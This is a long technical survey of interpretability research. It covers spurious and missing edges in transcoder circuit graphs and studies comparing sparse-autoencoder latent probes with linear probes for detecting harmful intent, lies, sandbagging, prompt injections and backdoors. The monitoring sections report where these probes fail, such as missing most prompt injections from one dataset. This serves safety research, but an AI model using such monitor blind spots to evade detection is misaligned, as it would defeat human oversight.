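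yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns the same solution, with two latents for each coordinate. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. This repeated input, p, has 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest.

The transcoder now learned an additional latent that fires on p and writes p, although the model has nothing like it. The sparsity penalty favours this latent because it handles p with one active latent instead of three. The latents for the first three coordinates stopped firing on p to avoid counting it twice, much as a general latent stops firing under absorption.

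An example with hand-chosen weights shows what happens to the edges. Let the additional latent have activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write to each of the first three outputs with weight 1. Let the ordinary latent for x₁ have activation ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2) and write only to y₁, with matching latents for x₂ and x₃. On p, the additional latent has activation 3 − 2 = 1 and the ordinary ones have activation 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the first three outputs are correctly 1. The outputs are also correct when just one of these three coordinates is 1. They are wrong when two are 1, but this adds little to the average error if such inputs are rare.

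The graph for p has edges from x₁, x₂ and x₃ to the additional latent, and from that latent to y₁, y₂ and y₃, which makes nine paths from inputs to outputs. Six of these are spurious, because each output in the model depends only on the corresponding input. The reconstruction of p is exact, so the error node is zero and can't be used to detect the spurious paths.

Suppose we lower x₂ from 1 to 0.5. The graph contains only the latent that was active on p, and that latent's activation falls to 0.5. Rerunning the transcoder also activates the latents for x₁ and x₃, at 0.25 each.

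| Output | Model | Graph | Transcoder rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| y₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y₃ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Changing the input exposes the false paths, provided the MLP recomputes its output. Suppressing the additional latent would not expose them, because this subtracts 1 from each of the three outputs, which is exactly the change expected from its outgoing edges. An experiment that starts at the latent can't reveal that the latent had the wrong causes, so the change has to start before the MLP.

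Olah generalises this check with the Jacobian, the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. On p, the model's Jacobian has non-zero entries only on the diagonal, while the transcoder's also has entries linking different coordinates. Training the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian removed the additional latent in this example. Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same kind of comparison between an MLP and its transcoder and found low similarity, so the problem probably isn't confined to toy models.

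Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the model, since it must match the model after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further because its latents can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network built to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them.

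The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Some first-layer latents recognised the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the XOR results and the final answer. A graph from this transcoder has direct paths from the inputs to the answer but no edge from the XORs to the answer. Deleting the XOR results between the layers stops the network from computing the answer, but the graph predicts no change.

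The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a concatenated length of √2, about 1.41, whereas two separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 2. Adding another layer to an existing latent therefore increases the penalty less than activating a new one.

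The researchers also looked for signs of this in language models. In GPT-2, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer graphs attributed almost all of the output to the first two layers, while graphs from ordinary transcoders spread the attribution evenly across layers. Both results fit the explanation, but they can't show which edges are false because nobody knows the true mechanisms in these models.

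### Edges that are missing for other reasons

A dictionary may have no latent for something the model uses, in which case the influence passes through an error node. Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. For a sentence ending "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with ordinary transcoders.

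An experiment with SAEs on Gemma-2-2B shows how much these nodes can matter. It used the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues, with prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the verb must agree with "girls". Replacing the residual-stream error at the last token with its average over the dataset, in every layer except the final two, reduced faithfulness to 0.13, so the model lost nearly all of its ability to choose the right verb form.

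They then kept the errors ablated but restored some latents to their original values. Restoring about 25 important latents around layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.8, probably because the errors in earlier layers carry information about the subject that the model needs to compute these latents. The dictionary can represent the result at layer 18 but not the steps leading to it, so the graph has the right latents but lacks the edges that explain them. The experimenters had hoped that restoring a single "plural subject" latent would be enough, but it did not fully repair the damage.

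Replacing an error with its value from a prompt with the other kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the errors contain relevant information. Removing the errors is weaker evidence for this, because it gives later layers unfamiliar activations and could break them regardless of what the errors contain. The results are preliminary, cover one task, and don't show whether the errors contain whole concepts that the SAEs failed to learn or only intermediate results with no simple meaning.

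The same experimenters found that average faithfulness can be misleading. The score divides by the difference between the whole model's result and the empty circuit's, so a small difference can inflate it. If these results are 0.6 and 0.5, a circuit that gives 0.9 has a faithfulness of (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 4. A few such prompts can raise the average enough to hide many failures. When the experimenters kept only prompts on which the model strongly preferred the right verb, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. A circuit with a good average can therefore still lack edges that matter on particular prompts.

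Other edges are missing because their target is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed "can't answer" latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including every latent that was active on either prompt in a pair. This works if the researcher can guess which comparison matters. Otherwise, the researcher has tens of millions of inactive latents to consider. The team suggests looking for those that a single ablation would switch on, which would also find latents that narrowly missed a TopK cutoff.

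Graphs built with frozen attention patterns also miss the influences that determine where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified the right option. They later found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these are crucial. The model probably uses them to determine where to attend, which is the step a reader would most want explained. The usual interventions can't reveal this step either, because they also freeze the attention patterns.

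None of these three causes is a fault in a particular latent, and a dictionary without absorption or splitting could still lack the same edges.

### Comparing a graph with a known mechanism

In toy models, an edge is false if it contradicts the built-in mechanism. Language models rarely have a known mechanism to check against, but researchers have partly worked out one in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote years later than whichever year the prompt gives and suppress earlier ones. This task was also one of the first on which Dunefsky and colleagues tried transcoders.

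*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, tested whether a cross-layer transcoder would recover this mechanism. The researchers trained one with about 590,000 latents and drew the graph for the prompt above. They then selected the latents with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs, ran the prompt with every possible year, and recorded which years each latent promoted.

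The strongest latent for the output "18" promotes numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would still promote 62 after 1790. This is easy to miss because in ordinary text the latent fires just before larger years in a list of dates, which makes "later year" a natural label. Another latent has an effect only when the prompt's year is 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. The 14th most influential of 137 latents promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, the opposite of what the task requires.

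Suppose a reader labels the strongest latent "later than the year in the prompt". They would then read its edge to "18" as "because 18 is later than 11, the model was more likely to say 18". This reading is false for this latent, since its preferences hardly depend on the 11, but the edge may still have the correct weight. GPT-2 might also combine several crude preferences into something that behaves like a comparison, in which case the graph would be right and only the label wrong.

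Goodfire can't settle this because the researchers didn't intervene on any edges. They also chose the latents from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts, and averaging over prompts might have removed some of the odd latents. The known mechanism also doesn't cover everything GPT-2 does on this task, so a latent that doesn't fit it isn't necessarily an error. The comparison shows that a graph can contain relevant latents without clearly recovering the mechanism, but it can't measure what fraction of edges are false.

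### Telling the causes apart

Someone who doubts an edge, or expected one that is missing, can check the possible causes in roughly this order. More than one may apply.

1. **Check how often the two latents fire together.** If the edge comes from weights alone and the latents almost never fire together on ordinary text, it is probably interference. This check doesn't work for negative weights.

2. **Change the source before an MLP and let the MLP recompute.** Then measure the output or a latent further on, not just the direct target. If the graph predicts a change that doesn't happen, the transcoder may be using a different mechanism, or another part of the model may be compensating.

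3. **Change the concept instead of the latent.** Edit the prompt, or remove the concept's probe direction from an earlier activation. If the output changes although the graph shows no path from that concept, see whether the latent for the concept was silent while a linear probe detected it. If another active latent writes the probe's direction, absorption is the likely cause.

4. **For a missing edge, relax the pruning and inspect the error nodes.** If several weak edges with related labels appear, the dictionary has probably split the concept. If much of the target's input comes from error nodes, the dictionary may have failed to represent the source.

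5. **Compare the prompt with one on which the model behaves differently.** Add the latents that are active only on the second prompt. If the source has a strong negative edge to one of them, the missing influence works by suppression.

6. **Repeat the intervention without freezing attention.** If the effect appears only now, the source acts by changing where the model attends, and no edge in the original graph could have shown it.

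## Did latent-based probes do worse than linear probes at detecting unsafe behaviour?

Latent-based probes usually did worse than linear probes, although the gap was often small and several studies found the opposite. These comparisons also matter for circuit graphs, because a latent that fails to activate affects both the graph and the latent-based probe. Probes are easier to score than graphs because researchers can label every test example in advance.

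There was good reason to expect latent-based probes to do better, because a linear probe can use every coordinate of the activation and so may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training texts, such as their punctuation. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to do this. If those latents match the model's own concepts, the probe should also work on unfamiliar texts. The most important tests therefore use out-of-distribution texts, which differ in source or style from the training texts.

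Most of the studies report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless prompts scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt has the higher score in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working monitor needs one, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts if its threshold is too high.

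### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a mid-sized open model, to detect prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

They took their harmful training prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

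The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, including one of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake. It also used two jailbreaks and two harmless transformations that were not in the training data. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the researchers trained on the weaker ones. This left 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

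The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single latent could fit even the training set, although in some cases the best one came fairly close to the linear probe out of distribution. A probe using about 20 latents could fit the training set and do nearly as well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

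The method for choosing the latents made little difference. One method took those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and another selected them with an L1 penalty.

The dictionary's training data mattered more. The original SAEs, from Gemma Scope, had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. Training them further on chats closed only about half the gap between the latent-based probes and the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats gave similar results, as did resetting some of the latents before the extra training. So the mismatch between the SAEs' training data and the task explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

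This is good evidence that the SAEs lacked a simple substitute for the probe's direction. It is weaker evidence about monitoring in general, because a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for a latent-based probe to do better.

### Scarce data, wrong labels and other languages

A latent-based probe might be more useful when the linear probe has too little data or poor labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks. Few of the tasks concern safety, and the full set includes recognising front-page headlines, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling basketball players from other athletes.

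The researchers used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they fitted a classifier to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression, which gives a linear probe, to small neural networks.

The researchers tried every available method, kept the one that did best on validation data, and only then ran it on the test data. They measured whether including latent-based probes among the methods improved the test result. Picking the best of many latent-based probes after seeing the test results would have overstated their performance.

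Adding latent-based probes to the options can make the result worse. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while a latent-based probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data. Someone who picks the probe with the higher validation score will choose the latent-based one, and their test score will be 0.02 lower. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

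The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They reduced the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Unbalanced classes.** They varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half the training labels.
- **Shifted texts.** On eight tasks, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

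Adding latent-based probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity or imbalance, even though the procedure sometimes chose them for up to 40 tasks. With wrong labels or shifted texts, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so the researchers compared a latent-based probe directly with logistic regression. The latent-based probe gave no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted texts.

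One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, shows how a monitor built on a latent could fail without warning. A single latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, so testing it only in English would have given no reason to doubt it. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on the shifted set, which was translated into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and didn't fire at all on French.

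The same researchers compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs seemed to give slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Deception

Deception is harder to detect than harmful intent because the text alone may not reveal that the model is lying. Smith and colleagues mention that linear probes also outperformed SAE probes in a comparison by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI systems. Later work with Apollo's datasets shows that linear probes also have trouble detecting deception.

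*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained linear probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets. The probes had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, but only 0.606 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves and scored on held-out examples reached 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on role-play gave the probes the wrong direction.

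They tested the idea behind latent-based probes, that a few well-chosen directions should transfer better than the whole activation, but with principal components instead of latents. Principal components are the directions along which the training activations vary most. They had a language model describe each of the top 100 components from example texts and rate how well that component would generalise. Keeping only the 19 with the best ratings raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading sets, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. So choosing a few directions by their meaning can help, at least for this model and training set, even though choosing a few latents did not help Smith and colleagues.

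In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) directly compared the two kinds of probe on deception, using layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents. They trained probes on 1,000 examples that covered invented, omitted and exaggerated facts, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression on raw activations and on latents.

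| The lie | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer under pressure from a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The latent-based probes scored slightly below the linear probes or matched them in every row. But most of these scores are near or below 0.5, which means that neither probe works in most of the comparisons. In the last row, both probes tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, and with results this poor, a difference of 0.04 or 0.05 is weak evidence that linear probes are better.

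The probes differed more in the share of lies they caught at their default thresholds. On the gender task, the probe on raw activations caught 22% and the one on latents caught 11%. On hazardous knowledge, they caught 32% and 13%. These figures suggest that a monitor using latents would miss more lies. However, the researchers didn't report false alarms, so the latent-based probe may have flagged fewer answers of every kind, which a lower threshold would change.

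### Malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether probes can recognise malicious prompts from sources they have never seen. The benchmark combines about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material such as an email that the model has to process. Fomin trained each probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. (Two closely related datasets counted as one here, which left 17 tests.)

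On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. A probe on all of an SAE's latents did worse on the new datasets, at 0.838.

The main comparison used raw activations from layer 31 and latents from layer 27, but the different layers probably don't explain the gap. Fomin also tried raw activations from layer 27, which gave 82.3% accuracy, compared with 81.8% at layer 31 and 74.5% for the latents.

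Most of the difference in accuracy comes from BIPIA, a large dataset made up mostly of prompt injections. The linear probe classified 63.1% of it correctly, and the latent-based probe 26.1%. BIPIA makes up a seventh of the benchmark, so it accounts for about 5 of the 7.3 percentage points between the linear probe's average accuracy (81.8%) and the latent-based probe's (74.5%). The latent-based probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 test sets, but its gains were mostly small, while several of its losses were above 10 points. A monitor can therefore do well on average and still miss a particular kind of attack.

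On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed, with the latent-based probe classifying 76.2% of prompts correctly and the linear probe 68.3%. The linear probe's threshold may explain some of this gap. The best linear probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, and a probe that ranks prompts this well but classifies only 68.3% of them correctly probably has a poorly placed threshold. If so, adjusting the threshold would improve the linear probe without using a dictionary.

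Even the better probe on Llama would be an imperfect monitor. At its default threshold, it caught 69.7% of plainly harmful requests and 66.7% of the hidden injections, and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, a classifier whose only input is the text, caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 27.4% of the injections, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts.

### Studies in which latents did better

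In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that latents had a slight advantage over raw activations in detecting biology-related misuse. A dangerous request may be spread over a long prompt, so they took each latent's highest activation in the prompt and trained a classifier on these maxima. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair to the raw activations. A latent is supposed to have its own meaning, so its maximum shows whether its concept occurred at any token. A single coordinate of an activation usually has no such meaning. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, −1), and the activations at two tokens are (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The concept scores 4 at the first token and −4 at the second, so a latent for it would have a maximum of 4. Taking the maximum of each coordinate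 instead gives (3, 3), which scores 3 − 3 = 0, so the concept no longer shows up.

A better baseline scores each token before combining them:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is the direction that detects the concept, and the weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. The weights depend on a second learned direction, q. Tokens with a higher q · xₜ get more weight, so the probe's output can depend mostly on the relevant part of the prompt.

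Kantamneni and colleagues compared these methods on 60 of their tasks. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, latent-based probes did better about 2% of the time. Taking the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the probes on raw activations could also use the weighted method. Anthropic's result could still be right for its own task, which may be one of the few where latents do better. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to Anthropic's dataset.

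The strongest practical result in favour of latents comes from a company report, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train the probes on artificial messages, though the probes would have to work on real ones. They read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

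The latent-based probe found a larger share of the personal data in real English and Japanese messages than any probe on raw activations, including those that weighted tokens as described above. Rakuten then deployed the latent-based probe, which Goodfire describes as the first known business use of SAEs to guard a language model.

Goodfire tried several classifiers and kept the best for each type of input, which was a random forest for latents and XGBoost for raw activations, so these probes were not strictly linear. Both methods build decision trees, which usually split the data on one input coordinate at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, whose individual coordinates mean little. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, so the choice of classifier may not explain the whole difference.

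The task also differs from detecting harmful intent, because a phone number is simple to recognise and the probe judges each token instead of the whole prompt. Goodfire suggests other reasons for the latent-based probe's success, including the unusually large difference between artificial and real messages, the Japanese text, and a fairly small dictionary of about 33,000 latents, which should split concepts less. The latents had no advantage on English text alone in a test that used artificial data. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the latent-based probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when partial matches counted.

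Goodfire develops and sells interpretability tools, and nobody seems to have repeated the test independently. Still, the result is a useful counterexample because Kantamneni and colleagues had no data from a working product.

A more recent exception concerns backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored copy, and selected the ten latents whose activations differed most between the two. They trained a classifier on these latents using one backdoor, then tested it on others without retraining. It beat the methods based on raw activations on five of six models, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81.

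The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latents. The latent-based classifier was again a random forest, and its inputs were chosen partly using a clean copy of the model. One of the raw-activation baselines was the difference between the average activations on triggered and clean prompts. The others came from probes trained to recognise misaligned behaviour in general, a different task. A linear probe trained on the same triggered and clean prompts would have been a closer match.

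### The results together

Scores in the table are AUROC unless marked otherwise. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty.

| Study | Task | Model | Data | Best linear probe | Best latent-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Gemma 2 9B IT | 4,046 training prompts, 3,850 test prompts from other sources | 0.999 | Lower, even with 20 or more latents |
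| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | Gemma-2-9B | Up to 1,024 training examples per task | Raw activations ahead on about 98% of tasks | Ahead on about 2% of tasks |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Four kinds of lie | Gemma-2-27B | 1,000 training examples of other lies | 0.35 to 0.67 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Fomin | Malicious prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 105,000 prompts, one dataset left out at a time | 0.912 | 0.838 |
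| Fomin | Malicious prompts | Gemma-3-27B | The same | 68.3% accuracy | 76.2% accuracy |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Unfamiliar backdoors | Six models, 4 to 32 billion parameters | Trained on one backdoor | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Goodfire | Personal data | Llama 3.1 8B | Artificial training messages, real test messages | Found less of the data (not strictly linear) | Found more of the data |

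Linear probes did better when researchers gave both kinds of probe the same labels and put real effort into the linear baseline, as Smith, Kantamneni and their colleagues did. The comparisons that favour latents are less even, but there are enough of them, on different enough tasks, that a latent-based probe is worth trying. The readable labels on its inputs are not a good reason to assume that it will generalise better.

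A linear probe also takes less compute, because it doesn't require training a dictionary first, so it is the natural default. Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into basic SAE research and expected linear probes to be useful for monitoring the most capable models with little compute. Apart from Rakuten's system, there is little public evidence of companies using latents in working monitors. Recent research on monitoring still relies on raw activations. For example, *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), a study of sabotage and deception, tests four kinds of probe, all of which read the residual stream at the same six layers.

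### Using latents to find flaws in datasets

Latents proved more useful for checking a probe's training data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by treating every question as harmless. The researchers matched the formatting of the two sets before training the probes in their main comparison.

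Cleaning the dataset helped the linear probe as well as the latent-based ones. Without it, the linear probe would probably have learned the same accidental differences and done worse on new prompts. The comparison therefore somewhat understates the SAE's contribution, because the linear probe's near-perfect score depended partly on a dataset that the SAE had helped to clean.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in other people's datasets. In one dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a single latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

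They also examined CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the models may have been too strict.

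On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then the linear probe. This makes sense because a threshold on one latent, unlike a more flexible probe, mostly can't learn the errors in its training labels. On the whole test set, however, all three had about the same accuracy.

A linear probe can expose such flaws too. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The advantage of latents is mostly convenience, because public websites already provide labels and example texts for them. Latents can also separate several flaws, while a linear probe combines everything it has learned into one score.

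Fomin turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. Let w be a latent's coefficient in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wᵢ its coefficient when dataset i is left out. Then

retention = the smallest value of wᵢ / w over all the datasets

If a latent's coefficient is 2.0 with all the datasets but drops to 0.06 without one of them, its retention is 0.03, and nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Of the 50 latents with the largest coefficients on each model, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma had a retention below 0.5. That cutoff is arbitrary, and on Llama the share rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

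Removing the 14 of these latents that Fomin identified on Llama didn't repair the probe. The AUROC changed by only about 0.001, because other latents carried much of the same information. Correcting the data before training, as Smith and colleagues did, avoids this problem and doesn't require a dictionary for the model that will be monitored. Since the flaws are in the texts, researchers can look for them with an SAE on a small open model and then train a linear probe on a larger one.

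## Do distorted latents explain why the latent-based probes fell short?

Distorted latents probably explain part of the shortfall, but nobody has measured how much. A probe misses cases when its latents don't activate on them, but it can also fall short for reasons unrelated to distortion. Most of these would produce the same result, a latent-based probe that does well on familiar texts and worse on unfamiliar ones.

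### The possible explanations

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise holds only for the training examples, a spurious correlation also holds for other texts from the same sources, and the true signal holds everywhere. Their latent-based probes were almost perfect on new prompts from the training sources, so noise can't have been the problem. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes must have relied more on spurious correlations than the linear probe did, or captured less of the true signal. The researchers suggest four possible reasons:

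- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Even a perfect dictionary would then need many latents to express it.
- The right latents may exist but be distorted, so that they miss some cases or fire on the wrong ones.
- The dictionary may have no latent for part of the concept, so the probe has to approximate that part with other latents.
- The dictionary may represent spurious cues as cleanly as the true signal. A probe with few latents would then be no more likely to pick the right ones.

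*Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, gives a more general explanation. Because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, its latents contain less information about any concept than the activations do. A missing latent is one way to lose information, so this explanation overlaps with the third reason in the list.

However, a probe with less information isn't necessarily worse. A linear probe can only use information it can read with a weighted sum, and a latent's threshold may make some information easier to read this way. The latent-based probe that Goodfire built for Rakuten did better than the methods it was compared with, despite having less information.

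### Probing the reconstruction

One experiment by Smith and colleagues helps to separate lost information from the other explanations. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. Apart from a constant, the probe's score is

w · x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

where w is the probe's direction, fᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The probe therefore uses every latent, weighted by how far that latent writes along w.

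Absorption alone shouldn't harm this probe. In the earlier example, the "short" latent writes the direction for "starts with S" as well as its own, so a probe for the letter can still detect that direction in the reconstruction. Splitting shouldn't harm it either, because the separate latents' contributions add up. But the probe can't use any information left in the error ε.

On out-of-distribution prompts, the probe on reconstructions scored lower than the probe on raw activations, by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAEs and by 0.039 with the SAEs fine-tuned on chats. On new prompts from the training sources, the gap was only about 0.002 with either set of SAEs. If these are differences in AUROC, the measure used for the other probes, the out-of-distribution score fell from about 0.999 to 0.951 with the original SAEs. The probe on reconstructions would then rank about 5% of harmful-harmless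 pairs wrongly, compared with 0.1% for the probe on raw activations.

This loss of 0.048 must come from reconstruction error, since the probe uses all the latents. Distortion that leaves the reconstruction intact, such as pure absorption, could explain only the sparse probes' deficit beyond that loss. The researchers plot the sparse probes' total deficit and describe it as generally small for probes with five or more latents. If it was also about 0.05, reconstruction error could account for all of it.

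Fine-tuning gives some reason to think the latents themselves also mattered. It reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, but closed about half the gap between the latent-based probes and the linear probe. It may have done this by producing latents that match harmful intent more closely. But the researchers warn that their set-up may be very noisy, so the contrast is only suggestive.

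The experiment can't settle the question because some distortion also shows up as reconstruction error. Suppose a latent for harmful intent has a threshold of 2, and the concept is present with strength 1.5. The latent doesn't fire, and if no other latent writes to that direction, all 1.5 ends up in the error. This appears as lost information in the results of the probe on reconstructions, even though the dictionary has the right latent.

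It is also unclear whether the information was lost. The SAE may have reconstructed unfamiliar prompts badly, or the probe may have learned a spurious direction from the reconstructions of familiar ones. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe scored close to 0.999 on held-out examples, the information would still be there and the original probe would have learned the wrong direction. Smith and colleagues don't report such a test.

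### What the activation function discards

Another way to look for lost information is to skip the activation function and train a classifier directly on Ex + b. An SAE has more latents than x has dimensions, so computing Ex + b normally loses nothing, and a linear classifier can do as well with it as with x. Any loss must come from setting latents to zero. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tried this on ImageNet, where skipping the activation function improved classification for the SAEs with few active latents.

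*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) raises the same concern about a TopK SAE with 64 active latents per token. But when its probes used each latent's maximum over the text, skipping the TopK function made no difference. A latent that narrowly misses the cutoff on one token may pass it on another, so dropping it on the first may matter less when a probe uses the whole text.

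The gap can be large. On a small set of images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports an F1 of about 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original representation, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of TopK latents and 0.752 for ordinary ReLU latents. But the linear classifier made more use of labels, so the comparison overstates what the SAEs lost.

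### How often latents stay silent

A latent's recall is the share of its concept's cases on which it fires. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, the letter latents performed worse than the linear probe, and those from sparser SAEs tended to have low recall. The latents' average F1 was highest with about 25–50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The researchers caution against treating these as ideal settings, because the results varied from letter to letter.

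Most concepts can't be labeled as definitively as the first letter of a word. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without such labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts on which it fired.

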